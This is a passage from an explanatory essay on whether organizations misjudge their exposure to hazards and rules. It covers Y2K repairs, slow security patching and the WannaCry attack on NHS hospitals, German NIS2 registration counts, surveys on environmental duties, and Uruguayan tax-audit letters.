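Quiggin concluded that most organizations should have chosen to "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only if it breaks. The exceptions were a few critical systems that had to run without interruption. Managers had little incentive to recommend fixing on failure, because they would be blamed if a system failed and get little credit for the savings. If they advised repairing everything and nothing went wrong, they could attribute that to the repairs.

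The Senate committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late may have done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed, using tools and experience from those that had started early. Multinational companies had fixed their local sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organizations set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others kept extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation.

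Quiggin replied that if borrowing other countries' work was enough, Australia should have done the same. That is fair advice for one country, but somebody had to do the work that the others borrowed. Italy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because by Quiggin's own account Italians repaired some critical systems. The Italian case therefore supports a small repair effort rather than none.

People who had worked on the repairs answered Quiggin in the comments under *Y2K*, a later essay written 25 years after the event. One software engineer reported finding faults that would have affected laboratories testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Such samples spoil, some tests are urgent, and a backlog builds up quickly. This is one person's recollection, but Quiggin accepted the general point that repairs to critical systems were worthwhile, and objected only to the other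 precautions. Quiggin had sat on the board of a government body with no date-critical systems, where the recommended precautions included checking the microwave ovens. The remaining dispute is mostly about the many systems between these extremes, which handle billing, payroll and accounts.

### The comparison that would settle it

The small number of failures at New Year 2000 does not show whether repairs were needed, because firms did not decide at random whether to make them. Suppose 100 firms have old software, and 20 of them will have a failure unless they repair it. All 100 make repairs, and only one has a failure. Another 100 firms have new software and do nothing, and one of them also has a failure. Both groups have one failure, so the repairs seem to have achieved nothing, although they prevented 19 failures. The results would be the same if the old software had been harmless and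 one firm in each group would have had a failure with or without repairs.

A fair test would compare the number and cost of failures between firms that had installed the fix and firms that had not, all running the same version of the same program. Quiggin notes in a later essay that nobody has seriously evaluated the repair effort.

The closest evidence that businesses underestimated the problem is a handful of cases in the Senate committee's list of glitches. Some merchants had not installed free upgrades to their CyberCash payment software, and their customers were charged twice. Retailers that had not updated their ICVerify software could not settle the day's card payments in a batch after closing. A small trucking firm in Portland was locked out of its accounts because it had not upgraded its BizWorks software. Each program had a real fault that an available upgrade fixed. But the list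 does not show how many merchants skipped the upgrades without trouble, and the committee could not verify every incident.

### When was it reasonable to wait?

The expected-cost calculation for fines also works for computer failures. Dennis's report estimated that a typical exposed firm with $750,000 in annual sales would lose $3,600 if its systems were down for a week. If the owner put the chance of that at 10%, the expected loss was $360. Y2K consultants charged about $150 an hour, so $360 would have bought less than two and a half hours of their time, and an owner could reasonably turn them down. By the same method, a firm with equal sales that could not operate at all without its computers would lose about $15,000 in the week. Its expected loss was $1,500, which was good reason to pay for at least a check. A merchant who could get the CyberCash upgrade free saved almost nothing by waiting.

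This sum leaves out the cost of repairs after a failure. Dennis warned that firms that put off repairs would all need the same few experts at the same time, and would pay dearly for them. The length of the wait depended on how many other firms' systems failed. Few failed, so putting off repairs turned out cheaper than an owner could have counted on in 1998.

Early signs suggested that many firms had little to fix. Of the owners who had acted by April 1998, 34% called the problem "not at all serious" for their business and another 24% "not very serious". Dennis thought that some had looked into it and found it inconsequential. That fits their spending better than the possibility that they had already fixed a serious problem. Of the firms that had acted, 29% had spent nothing so far, and another 27% had spent less than $1,000.

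So the evidence does not show that small firms as a group underestimated the hazard. The owners who called it a minor problem were closer to the outcome than Gartner or the Senate committee, though many of them may have been right by luck. In November 1999 John Koskinen, head of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, was most worried about organizations that had decided to fix problems as they occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999). Some of those organizations had presumably checked their systems and judged that they could cope with a breakdown. But almost a third of the exposed employers in the second Gallup survey had no plans even to assess their risk, so they could only guess whether it was safe to wait.

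Organizations that did check provide the better evidence of misjudgment. The Senate committee heard that many companies and public agencies found that their lists of computer systems were inaccurate or missing, and that they were more vulnerable to computer problems than they had believed. Before it began its Y2K work, the US Department of Defense did not know how many mission-critical systems it had.

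## Does slow security patching mean that organizations misjudge their risk?

Everyone knew the date of the Y2K bug in advance, but other software flaws come to light every day, and organizations can't know beforehand which ones attackers will use. When a software maker learns of a security flaw, it usually publishes a patch, a piece of code that customers install to correct the flaw. Attackers can then also learn that machines without the patch are vulnerable, so customers need to install it before attackers use the flaw against them.

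Many organizations install patches slowly. They may underestimate the danger, but they may also lack the staff to go faster or have good reasons to wait. If misjudgment is the cause, we would expect organizations to fix a flaw quickly once they know attackers are using it. If they lack staff, we would expect delays to grow with the number of patches. If they are waiting on purpose, we would expect them to hold off while a patch is new and might break something, then install it once others have tried it.

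### What the breach report measures

The most widely cited figures on patching come from a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Verizon measures patching using the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The catalog is a useful benchmark because CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it.

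Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* give these results:

| | Previous report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of KEV flaws an organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |
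| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |

The patching figures cover more than 13,000 organizations. Much of the evidence comes from automatic scans of their computers, so it shows what they did rather than what they said in a survey. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) says that Qualys, which sells scanning software, contributed more than a billion anonymized records over four yearly reports. Organizations that pay for such scans probably know more about their security flaws than the average company.

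The 26% sounds worse than it is, because it counts only complete fixes. Qualys counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine, and about 9% of these stayed open in the long run. Suppose an organization has a flaw on 14 machines, and each machine has an independent 9% chance of staying unfixed. The chance that it fixes all 14 is:

0.91¹⁴ ≈ 0.27

So organizations could fix nine machines in ten and still have a full-fix rate near 26%. In practice, the unfixed machines probably cluster in the same places, and an attacker may need only one unfixed machine.

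Flaws on the list also differ in how dangerous they are, as Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, warns in runZero's *Beyond bugs*. CyberScoop reports that attackers had used 65% of them during the previous year, which leaves about a third with no recent attacks on record. An organization that leaves an old flaw on an isolated machine may have judged the risk correctly.

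Attackers got in by exploiting security flaws in 31% of breaches whose starting point is known, excluding those caused by employees' own errors or misuse. That was the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords at 13%, but most of these breaches began some other way. Slow patching did not cause all of the 31%, because attackers sometimes use a flaw before a patch exists.

### Informed, but still slow

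The organizations in Qualys's records had a scanner that detected the flaw, and CISA had announced that attackers were using it. Yet 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. Assuming somebody read the scan results, these organizations knew about the flaw. In the terms used for hazards, they had made neither a scope error nor a gap error.

Organizations that patch slowly could still have made a consequence error. A manager can know that attackers are using a flaw but assume they will pick a bigger target. Scan records can't reveal this belief. A better test is to notify some owners of vulnerable systems but not others, then compare how fast the two groups patch.

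A minority of organizations did much better than the rest with the same public information. They judged for themselves which flaws attackers were likely to use, and patched 63.7 million instances in 2025 before CISA listed the flaws. This suggests that better judgment leads to faster patching, although these organizations may also have had more money and staff.

### More patches than staff can install

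The evidence for incapacity is stronger. Between the two Verizon reports, the median number of KEV flaws per organization rose by 45% and the time to fix one rose by 34%. Multiplying the median number of flaws by the share fully fixed gives a rough idea of what a typical organization completed:

Previous report: 11 × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 flaws

2026 report: 16 × 0.26 ≈ 4.2 flaws

This comparison mixes a median with an overall share, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, we would expect roughly this result if organizations worked as hard as before but had more to do.

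Qualys's records support the same conclusion. The number of KEV instances rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Based on the shares still open at day 28, organizations closed about 216 million instances within 28 days in the first year and 343 million in the second, a rise of 59%. They closed more instances, but a larger share was still open at day 28. The totals may exaggerate the growth in each organization's workload, because they would also rise if Qualys gained customers or its customers scanned more machines.

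Verizon's researchers suggest that organizations may be close to a "speed of light" for patching. Even the best fix only 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. The lead author, Alex Pinto, told an audience that patching faster is now "impossible", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Abbasi argues that only automated repair would close the gap, and that adding staff or more of the current tools would not. Qualys sells products for automated repair. The records also cover only what organizations achieve with their existing budgets, so they don't show how fast organizations could patch with larger ones.

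The limit also depends on how the software updates. In *SoK*, a survey of research on AI and software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Updates that installed silently reached half of the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

More staff would not remove every delay either. In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) studied 132 late patching tasks over four years at an Australian state health agency and the American company that patched its 1,500 servers. Staff from both organizations knew about the tasks because they met regularly to review a shared list of outstanding work. The most common cause of delay was coordination between teams, and most delays occurred during installation rather than while finding or testing the patch. Staff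 planned one week to replace an outdated web browser, but the job took almost 11 months. After more than three months, the agency still had to confirm that it had approved the contractor's quote, and the contractor still had to supply a list of the affected servers.

The researchers chose only delayed tasks, at two organizations, so the study cannot show how often patching is late. It does show that people can know about a flaw, intend to fix it and still take most of a year to do it.

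A lack of capacity is hard to separate completely from misjudged risk, because an organization chooses how many people to employ on patching. If its directors underestimate what a breach would cost, they will hire too few people, who will then fall behind even on flaws they understand well. The growth in workload is a good explanation for why patching slowed between the two reports, but not for why organizations had so little spare capacity to begin with.

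### When waiting makes sense

Installing a patch can go wrong. It may crash a system, clash with other software or fail to fix the flaw. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this into a calculation. Their rule is to install a patch as soon as:

P(bad patch) × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ P(breach) × cost of recovering from the breach

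An administrator who waits to install a patch lets other users test it first. The chance that the patch is bad falls as those users install it and report problems, but the chance of a breach rises as more attackers learn to use the flaw.

To measure how often patches were faulty, the team examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public database of security flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch to judge. The makers later revised or withdrew 20 of the remaining 112 patches, or 18%. Half of these problems came to light within about 18 days. Because discoveries slowed after 10 days and again after 30, the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points.

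Waiting 18 days would have avoided about half of the bad patches, cutting the chance of installing one from 18% to 9%. If a breach costs five times as much to repair as a bad patch, waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a breach by less than 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 percentage points. The factor of five is invented, and the real ratio varies a great deal. Waiting is less risky for a private server behind a firewall than for a public website that handles money.

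Beattie and colleagues concluded that slow patching is "not a failure, but a rational choice", but their data show only that it could be rational. They did not ask administrators why they had waited, and they could not measure the chance of a breach, which is half of the calculation. They joked in a footnote that their advice to wait would work much less well if everyone followed it, since somebody has to install the patch first.

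Reasoned delay explains little of what Verizon found. An administrator following this advice would have installed nearly every patch by day 30, but the median time to a full fix was 43 days, and some instances had no prospect of being fixed. Waiting is also most dangerous for the flaws on CISA's list. Owners may have isolated some of the remaining machines from the network instead, because patching them would break something important.

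### WannaCry and England's hospitals

The best evidence that organizations misjudge their risk comes from a case that officials investigated afterwards, because scan records contain no information about what organizations believe. On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not its target. Staff at 34 trusts could not use infected devices, and many of the other 46 trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Trusts Fail Government Cybersecurity Tests* puts the cost at £92 million.

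The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018), by the UK's public spending watchdog, lists the warnings that came before the attack:

- In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office told trusts that they needed "robust plans" to stop using Windows XP, an old operating system, by April 2015.
- In July 2016 two official reviews warned the Department that cyber attacks could cut hospitals off from patient records.
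- On 17 March and 28 April 2017 NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent trusts critical alerts asking them to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry.

The first alert came 56 days before the attack. A trust that patched at the median speed in Verizon's 2026 report would have finished 13 days before the attack. A trust that waited 30 days for others to try the patch, then installed it promptly, would also have finished in time. Reasoned delay is therefore a poor explanation for the infections.

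Some devices went unpatched because organizations could not patch them. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, for which no patch was available before the attack, including medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, that only the manufacturer could update. But most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, and NHS Digital said that every infected organization could have protected itself with relatively simple steps, including changes to its firewall. Workload may also have contributed, since 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain.

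NHS Digital's review found that trusts had tended to overestimate how ready they were for a cyber attack (a gap error) and had generally not identified cyber security as a risk to patients (a consequence error). NHS Digital blamed a lack of understanding rather than neglect.

The trusts' confidence can also be checked against NHS Digital's inspections of 88 trusts before the attack, which none passed. But the inspections were voluntary, so those trusts may not have been typical. NHS Digital reached its verdict after the attack, and because it had sent the alerts itself, it had some interest in blaming the trusts. The National Audit Office gives no figures for how ready the trusts had thought they were.

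Infection was also partly a matter of luck. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that WannaCry hit early in the day, before a researcher found a way to stop it. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership.

NHS Digital could not order trusts to act on the alerts, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. The Department therefore did not know how exposed the health service was either, even though it had inspection results for more than a third of the trusts.

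The record of NHS trusts after WannaCry suggests that ignorance of the risk was not the main problem, since the attack should have made them aware of it. By the following year, NHS Digital had inspected 200 trusts, and all of them had failed. Some had still not installed critical patches, according to ITPro's *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment*. In a later count, one of 204 trusts had passed.

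NHS Digital responded that the standard was "quite a high bar" for organizations with such complex systems, Computer Weekly reported. A trust had to score 100% to pass. The average score was 63%, up from an estimated 50% in 2017, and officials considered some of the failing trusts acceptable. As with Veritas's GDPR checklist, the average score is more informative than the all-or-nothing pass rate. Scores improved slowly even though hospital managers must have known about the danger, which suggests that many trusts lacked the means to improve faster.

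### Is it still safe to wait 10 or 30 days?

Beattie and colleagues' advice depended on attackers being slow. Many people now expect AI to make attackers faster, because it can help them find flaws and work out how to exploit them. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites a judgment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI is already speeding up attacks "from months to hours".

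*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that, in the Zero Day Clock dataset, the median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The paper notes that the data do not prove that AI caused the drop.

The size of the fall is also misleading. The dataset covers only exploited flaws, and the figures date from 1 July 2026. A flaw disclosed at the start of 2025 was then about 18 months old, so it could not yet have shown a delay of 771 days. Flaws from 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 will raise the 2025 median.

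Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their publication, so that flaws from every year have the same amount of time to be listed. The median time from publication to listing for these flaws was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. CISA had listed between 24% and 30% of them by the day they were published.

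According to the security firm Mandiant, attackers in 2018 and 2019 first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. By 2023 the average had fallen to 5 days, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Most of this fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned published patches into working attacks on web browsers within hours, which shows that AI can further shorten the time defenders have to install patches. Lbath and colleagues find that real attacks have not yet followed these demonstrations. They suggest that defenders may be keeping up with the extra findings, or that attackers may not yet use such systems at scale or in ways that appear in the records.

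The clearer change so far is in workload. Between January and October 2026, 89,749 new flaws were published, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Verizon's latest figures only cover incidents up to 31 October 2025, before this surge. If organizations patch slowly mainly because they can't keep up, the next report should show slower patching.

With or without AI, a fixed wait of 10 or 30 days is now too long for flaws that attackers use soon after publication, half of which are on CISA's list within 5 days. For an ordinary flaw, waiting can make sense. CISA's list held about 1,500 flaws in February 2026, while Lbath and colleagues count more than 300,000 published in a decade, so only about 0.5% reach the list. Even if every listed flaw led to a breach, that would be below the 1.8% threshold in the example above. The list misses some attacks, and patches may have become more reliable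 since 2001, which would lower the threshold. Still, the sensible policy is to patch at once when there are signs that attackers will use a flaw, and to take more time over the rest.

An organization that adopted a 30-day patching rule when attackers took two months to exploit flaws may have judged its risk correctly at the time. If it still applies that rule to every flaw without checking whether attackers have become faster, it is now making a consequence error.

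## Do firms recognise when a new law covers them?

The hospital trusts that WannaCry hit had received alerts addressed to them, but a company that falls under a new law often hears nothing from the authorities and has to find out for itself that the law applies. Officials in Germany have several times published the number of companies on the register for the country's new cybersecurity law, which gives a rare indication of how many companies find out.

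The law implements NIS2, an EU directive on the security of networks and information systems. It took effect on 6 December 2025 and gave organizations three months to register with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). They must also manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents.

### Working out whether the law applies

Companies must determine for themselves whether they are in scope, because the BSI does not check automatically, as the law firm Heuking's *NIS-2* (2026) explains. *NIS-2 Registration* (2026), a guide from the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, gives the usual test: a company is in scope if it works in one of 18 sectors and has either at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and balance-sheet total (roughly, the value of its assets). A food producer with 50 employees is therefore in scope even if its sales are modest, but one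 with 30 employees, €12 million in turnover and €4 million in assets is not, because its balance-sheet total is too low.

The test has exceptions. Companies that provide DNS services, which translate web addresses into the numbers computers use, are in scope at any size, according to DENIC's *BSI registration under NIS 2*. Plate, a security consultant, reports that even large corporate groups overlook subsidiaries that run IT for their sister companies, although such a subsidiary can fall under the law in its own right. Some manufacturers need a legal opinion to tell whether the product categories in the law describe what they make, so they can make a scope error without being careless.

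The BSI offers an online self-check, whose result is not binding. *Ein Jahr NIS-2* ("one year of NIS2"; Löw, 2026) reports that companies and others had opened it more than 560,000 times by late 2026, or about 19 times for every organization the government expected to register. The law probably didn't cover many of these visitors, and some must have come more than once, so the figure shows wide interest but not how many covered companies opened the check.

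A company that fails to register can be fined up to €500,000. The most important organizations can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for neglecting risk management or incident reports.

### How the register filled up

While the law was being passed, the interior ministry assumed that about 29,500 organizations would have to register. The counts in the table come from heise online's *BSI* (February and March), SCHUTZWERK (May), Born's 2026 *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (July), and Löw (September).

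| Date in 2026 | Registered | Share of 29,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 4,500 | 15% |
| 6 March (legal deadline) | about 11,500 | 39% |
| End of May | about 18,500 | 63% |
| 1 July | 19,058 | 65% |
| End of September | 20,141 | 68% |

More than 4,000 organizations registered in the last week before the deadline. If the BSI had stopped counting on 27 February, it would have listed them all as missing, though most presumably already knew they had to register. About 7,000 more registered in the 12 weeks after the deadline.

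Some companies registered late for practical reasons. The BSI's portal opened only on 6 January, two months before the deadline. To use it, a company needs a digital certificate that arrives by post, and heise reports a processing time of five to ten working days. The company must also supply its public internet addresses, which the person filling in the form may not have to hand. A company that started in late February could easily have finished a few weeks late. These practical reasons don't explain why a company was still unregistered in September.

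When registrations remained low, the BSI wrote to industry associations that it expected companies to register by 31 July. The law firm Reed Smith points out that this was not a formal extension, so companies that had missed the 6 March deadline were still in breach. The new date had little visible effect. Only about 1,600 more organizations registered between the end of May and the end of September.

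This slowdown suggests that the organizations still missing in September were probably unaware of their duty, determined not to register, or not in scope at all. A company that knew it was in scope and was only waiting to see whether the law would be enforced had good reason to register by 31 July. The letter was also poorly suited to reaching unaware companies, because a manager who thinks NIS2 is about power stations may skip a trade association's circular on it.

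By 4 December 2026 the BSI was contacting organizations it believed should have registered, and had taken steps towards opening fine proceedings. Löw reports no fines. From 2027 the portal will ask each new registrant how long it has been in scope, which will make late registration harder to hide. If the BSI also asked when the registrant first realized it was in scope, the answers would help show whether firms register late because they don't know the law covers them, which the registration count can't show.

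### Are a third of the companies really missing?

In August 2026 the German government said it saw no registration gap. According to Born, the government explained that the draft law's estimate of 29,850 organizations came from the Federal Statistical Office and was based on data from 2019 to 2022. Companies have since grown, shrunk, merged and closed.

The result depends heavily on this estimate. If 29,850 is right, about 9,700 organizations had still not registered at the end of September. If the true number is a quarter lower, at about 22,400, nine in ten had registered and only about 2,250 had not.

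The government is responsible for putting the law into practice, so it has an interest in the lower number, and it offered no better estimate. The BSI would also have no reason to pursue unregistered organizations if the gap weren't real. The register itself contains an error in the other direction. Plate knows of companies that registered as a precaution despite justified doubts about whether they had to, and these make the count look more complete than it is.

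### Unaware, unsure or unwilling

At the BSI's 2026 security congress, BSI official Manuel Bach described several companies that the BSI considers obliged to register but that decided not to after consulting lawyers and top management. *21st BSI Security Congress* adds that company leaders apparently do not want to stir up trouble. These companies had clearly heard of the law. Some may believe that they are out of scope, though Bach warned that companies cannot choose whether the law covers them, just as they cannot choose whether they owe tax. Others seem to have judged that not registering was safer, which is at most a consequence error.

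Bach also cited a BSI study from late 2025 in which almost half of German companies had not heard the term "NIS-2". But most German companies are too small for the law or work in sectors it does not cover, so they had little need to know the term. If awareness rises with size, as it did for the GDPR in Britain, it was probably higher among the companies that the law covers. In a bachelor's thesis that Younes Ahmadzei presented at the same congress, many small and medium-sized companies said they had begun to deal with NIS2 only in early 2026, although the EU had adopted the directive in December 2022.

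The most alarming figures come from *Wake-up call for German economy* (2026), a press release from Schwarz Digits, an IT company that sells security services. In its survey of 1,001 German companies, 48% "mistakenly" assumed that NIS2 did not affect them. Among companies with 10 to 49 employees and more than €10 million in revenue, the share was up to 92%.

Only about 30,000 companies are in scope, so if 48% of all German companies were wrong in this way, Germany could have at most 62,500 companies (30,000 ÷ 0.48). It has many times that number. The 48% figure could still be right if Schwarz Digits interviewed mostly companies in regulated sectors, but the release describes the survey as representative of German companies and gives no method for deciding which companies were mistaken.

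Many of the 92% may have been right that the law does not affect them. Schwarz Digits treats these small companies as in scope because their revenue exceeds €10 million, but to be covered they must also have a balance-sheet total above €10 million and operate in a regulated sector. A wholesaler with 20 employees and high sales, for example, often has few assets.

For *Companies Suffered Damage from Cyberattacks and Are Sceptical About NIS-2*, the research institute ZEW asked about 1,100 companies in manufacturing and the information economy, in December 2025 and January 2026, whether they expected NIS-2 to affect them. About 200 did, and ZEW did not try to judge whether the rest were wrong. Of the companies that considered themselves affected, 57% said they already complied with most of the new rules.

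That 57% illustrates a general weakness of readiness surveys. A company that wrongly thinks it is out of scope never reaches the question about compliance, so the result describes only companies that know the law covers them. The companies left out may still be close to compliance. Plate estimates that three-quarters of the measures NIS2 requires are also in ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, so a well-run company could meet most of the law without having heard of it.

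According to Plate, companies complied faster with DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, than with NIS2, because BaFin, the German financial supervisor, held institutions strictly to account. Financial firms may also have found it easier to tell that the rules covered them. A bank needs a licence to operate, so both the bank and BaFin already know that BaFin supervises it. Under NIS2, the BSI had to wait for thousands of food producers and machine builders to come forward.

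Austrian companies have until 4 January 2027 to register under the country's version of NIS2, according to its chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026). Those registrations will provide another count. Deloitte has found many Austrian companies unsure whether NIS2 or the EU's AI Act covers them.

### Hearing of a law without knowing whether it applies

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security requirements for products that contain software or connect to a network, from smart locks to accounting programs. It applies to small companies as well as large ones. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed small and medium-sized companies about the law in February and March 2026 for its *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026).

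Martel Innovate's *Cyber Resilience Act for SMEs*, a consultancy's summary, reports on a survey that drew 194 responses from 31 countries. Of the respondents, 66% had heard of the act, and one in five were unsure whether it applied to them. The summary also reports that 54% had little or no understanding of conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements.

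The two headline figures don't establish that many companies know of the act but are unsure whether it covers them. About 66 of the 194 respondents had not heard of the act before the survey, and about 39 were unsure whether it applied to them. All 39 could have been among the 66. A breakdown of the unsure companies by prior awareness would show whether doubt persists once a company has heard of the law.

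A company that sees a 50% chance that the act applies to it may be judging a difficult case well, and its doubt gives it a reason to find out. A confident but mistaken "no" is more dangerous, and a survey can detect it only by checking the answer against the company's products.

The 66% is probably too high for small companies in general, since people who have never heard of an act are less likely to answer a survey about it. Awareness also doesn't seem to be growing quickly. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026), based on 843 respondents from the software world, found no improvement over the previous year's survey.

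Smaller companies had less capacity to work out whether the law covered them. In the ENISA survey, 57% of micro-companies, the smallest size class, had nobody responsible for cybersecurity. In such a company, the person who writes the software and answers customers' emails may also have to decide whether the law applies.

### What a list of activities reveals

British environmental regulators ran NetRegs, a website that explained environmental duties to small businesses, and repeatedly surveyed such businesses. To find out whether businesses misjudged their own position, interviewers first asked, without prompting, whether the business did anything that could harm the environment. Then they read out a list of activities and asked again. Earlier NetRegs research had counted storing chemicals, fuels, oils or waste among the harmful activities.

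The answers changed dramatically. The figures below come from Bdaily's *Businesses underestimating environmental damage* (2006) and NetRegs' *SME-nvironment 2007* (2007).

| Survey | Harmful activity, asked openly | Harmful activity, after the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2006 | 8% | 43% |
| 2007 | 15% | 49% |

In 2007, about seven in ten of the businesses that recognized an activity on the list had not thought of it when asked an open question (34 of 49). In the earlier survey, it was about eight in ten. Their owners knew they had an oil tank or a pile of waste in the yard but had not connected it with the phrase "harm to the environment". Companies can make similar scope errors under NIS2 when they know exactly what they produce but don't recognize it in the name of a sector.

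Some of the jump comes from ordinary forgetting, because a list helps people remember. In a later NetRegs survey in Scotland and Northern Ireland, 74% of businesses named something they had done to protect the environment without prompting, and 93% did so with a list. If forgetting had the same effect on harmful activities, a list would have raised the 2007 figure from 15% to only about 19%, not to 49%. But people are keener to mention good deeds than bad ones, so some owners may have known about the harm and admitted it only when an interviewer asked about a specific activity.

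Others may have disagreed with the list. An owner who keeps heating oil in a sound tank can reasonably say that it harms nothing. The law may still apply, so the question about harm is only an indirect test of whether businesses know the law covers them.

In a 2003 NetRegs survey of more than 8,000 small and medium-sized businesses, only 18% could name any environmental law affecting them without help (IEMA, *small firms are failing green test*, 2003). A business may still obey a law it cannot name. A garage owner, for example, may dispose of used oil correctly without knowing which regulation requires it. Ten years later, 81% of businesses surveyed in Scotland and Northern Ireland were still not aware of a law that applied to them, although awareness rose significantly after prompting (NetRegs, 2013).

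Answers to the open question about harm also showed that time alone did not correct the mistake. The share of businesses that saw any of their activities as harmful was 6% in NetRegs' *SME-nvironment 2003* (2003) and 9% in NetRegs' *SME-nvironment Survey 2009* (2009). Small British firms learned of the GDPR much faster, but it was a single law with one name and one well-publicized deadline, whereas a small business's environmental duties are spread over many laws, few of which make the news.

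An authority looking for companies that have overlooked a law will therefore learn more by asking what they do than whether the law affects them. Companies can answer similar questions in the BSI's self-check, but only those that have already heard of NIS2 have a reason to use it.

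## When do firms overestimate the burden or the threat of a rule?

Firms that know about a rule can still overestimate how strictly it will be enforced or how much it will cost them. Small businesses in Uruguay know they must pay value added tax (VAT), but they think an audit is more than three times as likely as it is. Industries have repeatedly forecast that a new rule would cost far more than it did. If firms exaggerate some parts of their exposure and miss others, a general warning that they are at risk could reinforce the exaggeration without alerting them to what they missed.

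### Letters from the tax office

In August 2015, Uruguay's tax authority sent certified letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) used the letters to test the standard economic theory of evasion, in which a firm weighs the tax it saves against the chance and size of a penalty. About three-quarters of the firms in the main experiment had five or fewer employees.

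A random draw decided which of four letters each of these firms received:

| Letter | What it added to the standard text | Firms | VAT paid in the first year, compared with the standard letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 2,064 | – |
| Audit statistics | The chance of an audit within three years, and the usual penalty | 10,272 | +7.0% |
| Evasion and audits | Evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit | 2,039 | +7.1% |
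| Public goods | What the state could buy if evaders evaded 10% less, such as 42,000 computers for schoolchildren | 2,017 | +5.1% |

The audit-statistics letter gave each firm real figures drawn from its own random sample of 50 similar firms. The figures showed how often the sampled firms had been audited and what penalty evaders had paid. The stated chance of an audit ranged from 2% to 25% and averaged 11.7%. The stated penalty averaged 30.6% of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself. Because two firms with the same real risk could receive different figures, the researchers could test whether higher figures brought in more tax.

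The authority sent a fifth letter to 4,048 other firms that it had identified as high-risk. It told half of them they had a 25% chance of an audit in the following year and the other half that they had a 50% chance, and it committed to auditing at those rates.

Nine months later the team surveyed firms in the main experiment by email. Among 137 respondents whose letters had said nothing about audits, the average estimate of the chance of an audit within three years was 40.7%, compared with the true 11.7%. Their average estimate of the penalty was 30.5%, which was almost exactly right. If an audit finds all the evasion, the expected bill for evading $100 of tax is:

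True values: 0.117 × $130.60 ≈ $15

Firms' beliefs: 0.407 × $130.50 ≈ $53

So these firms overestimated the expected bill by a factor of about three and a half, entirely because they overestimated the chance of an audit. Even their estimate of $53 is less than the $100 saved, so an owner who cared only about the average outcome would still have evaded.

About four in ten respondents put the chance of an audit at exactly 50%, an answer people sometimes give when they have no idea. The average was still 34.1% without those answers. Respondents who felt "very sure" were no more accurate, with an average of 45.7%. A bigger weakness of the survey is that only about a quarter of the invited firms started it, so the respondents may not be typical.

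### Does fear ignore the odds?

The audit-statistics letter made beliefs more accurate. Its recipients put the chance of an audit at 35.2% on average, about five points lower than firms that received no such information. They paid 7% more VAT in the first year, although the standard theory predicts that firms will pay less tax when they learn that audits are rarer than they thought. In the second year, the effect on VAT payments was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

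Uruguayan firms evade an estimated 26% of the VAT they owe, so a 7% rise in payments would recover about a fifth of the missing tax (0.07 × 74 ÷ 26). Bérgolo and colleagues put the share at 27% because they divide 7 by 26, but the 7% is a share of tax paid and the 26% is a share of tax due.

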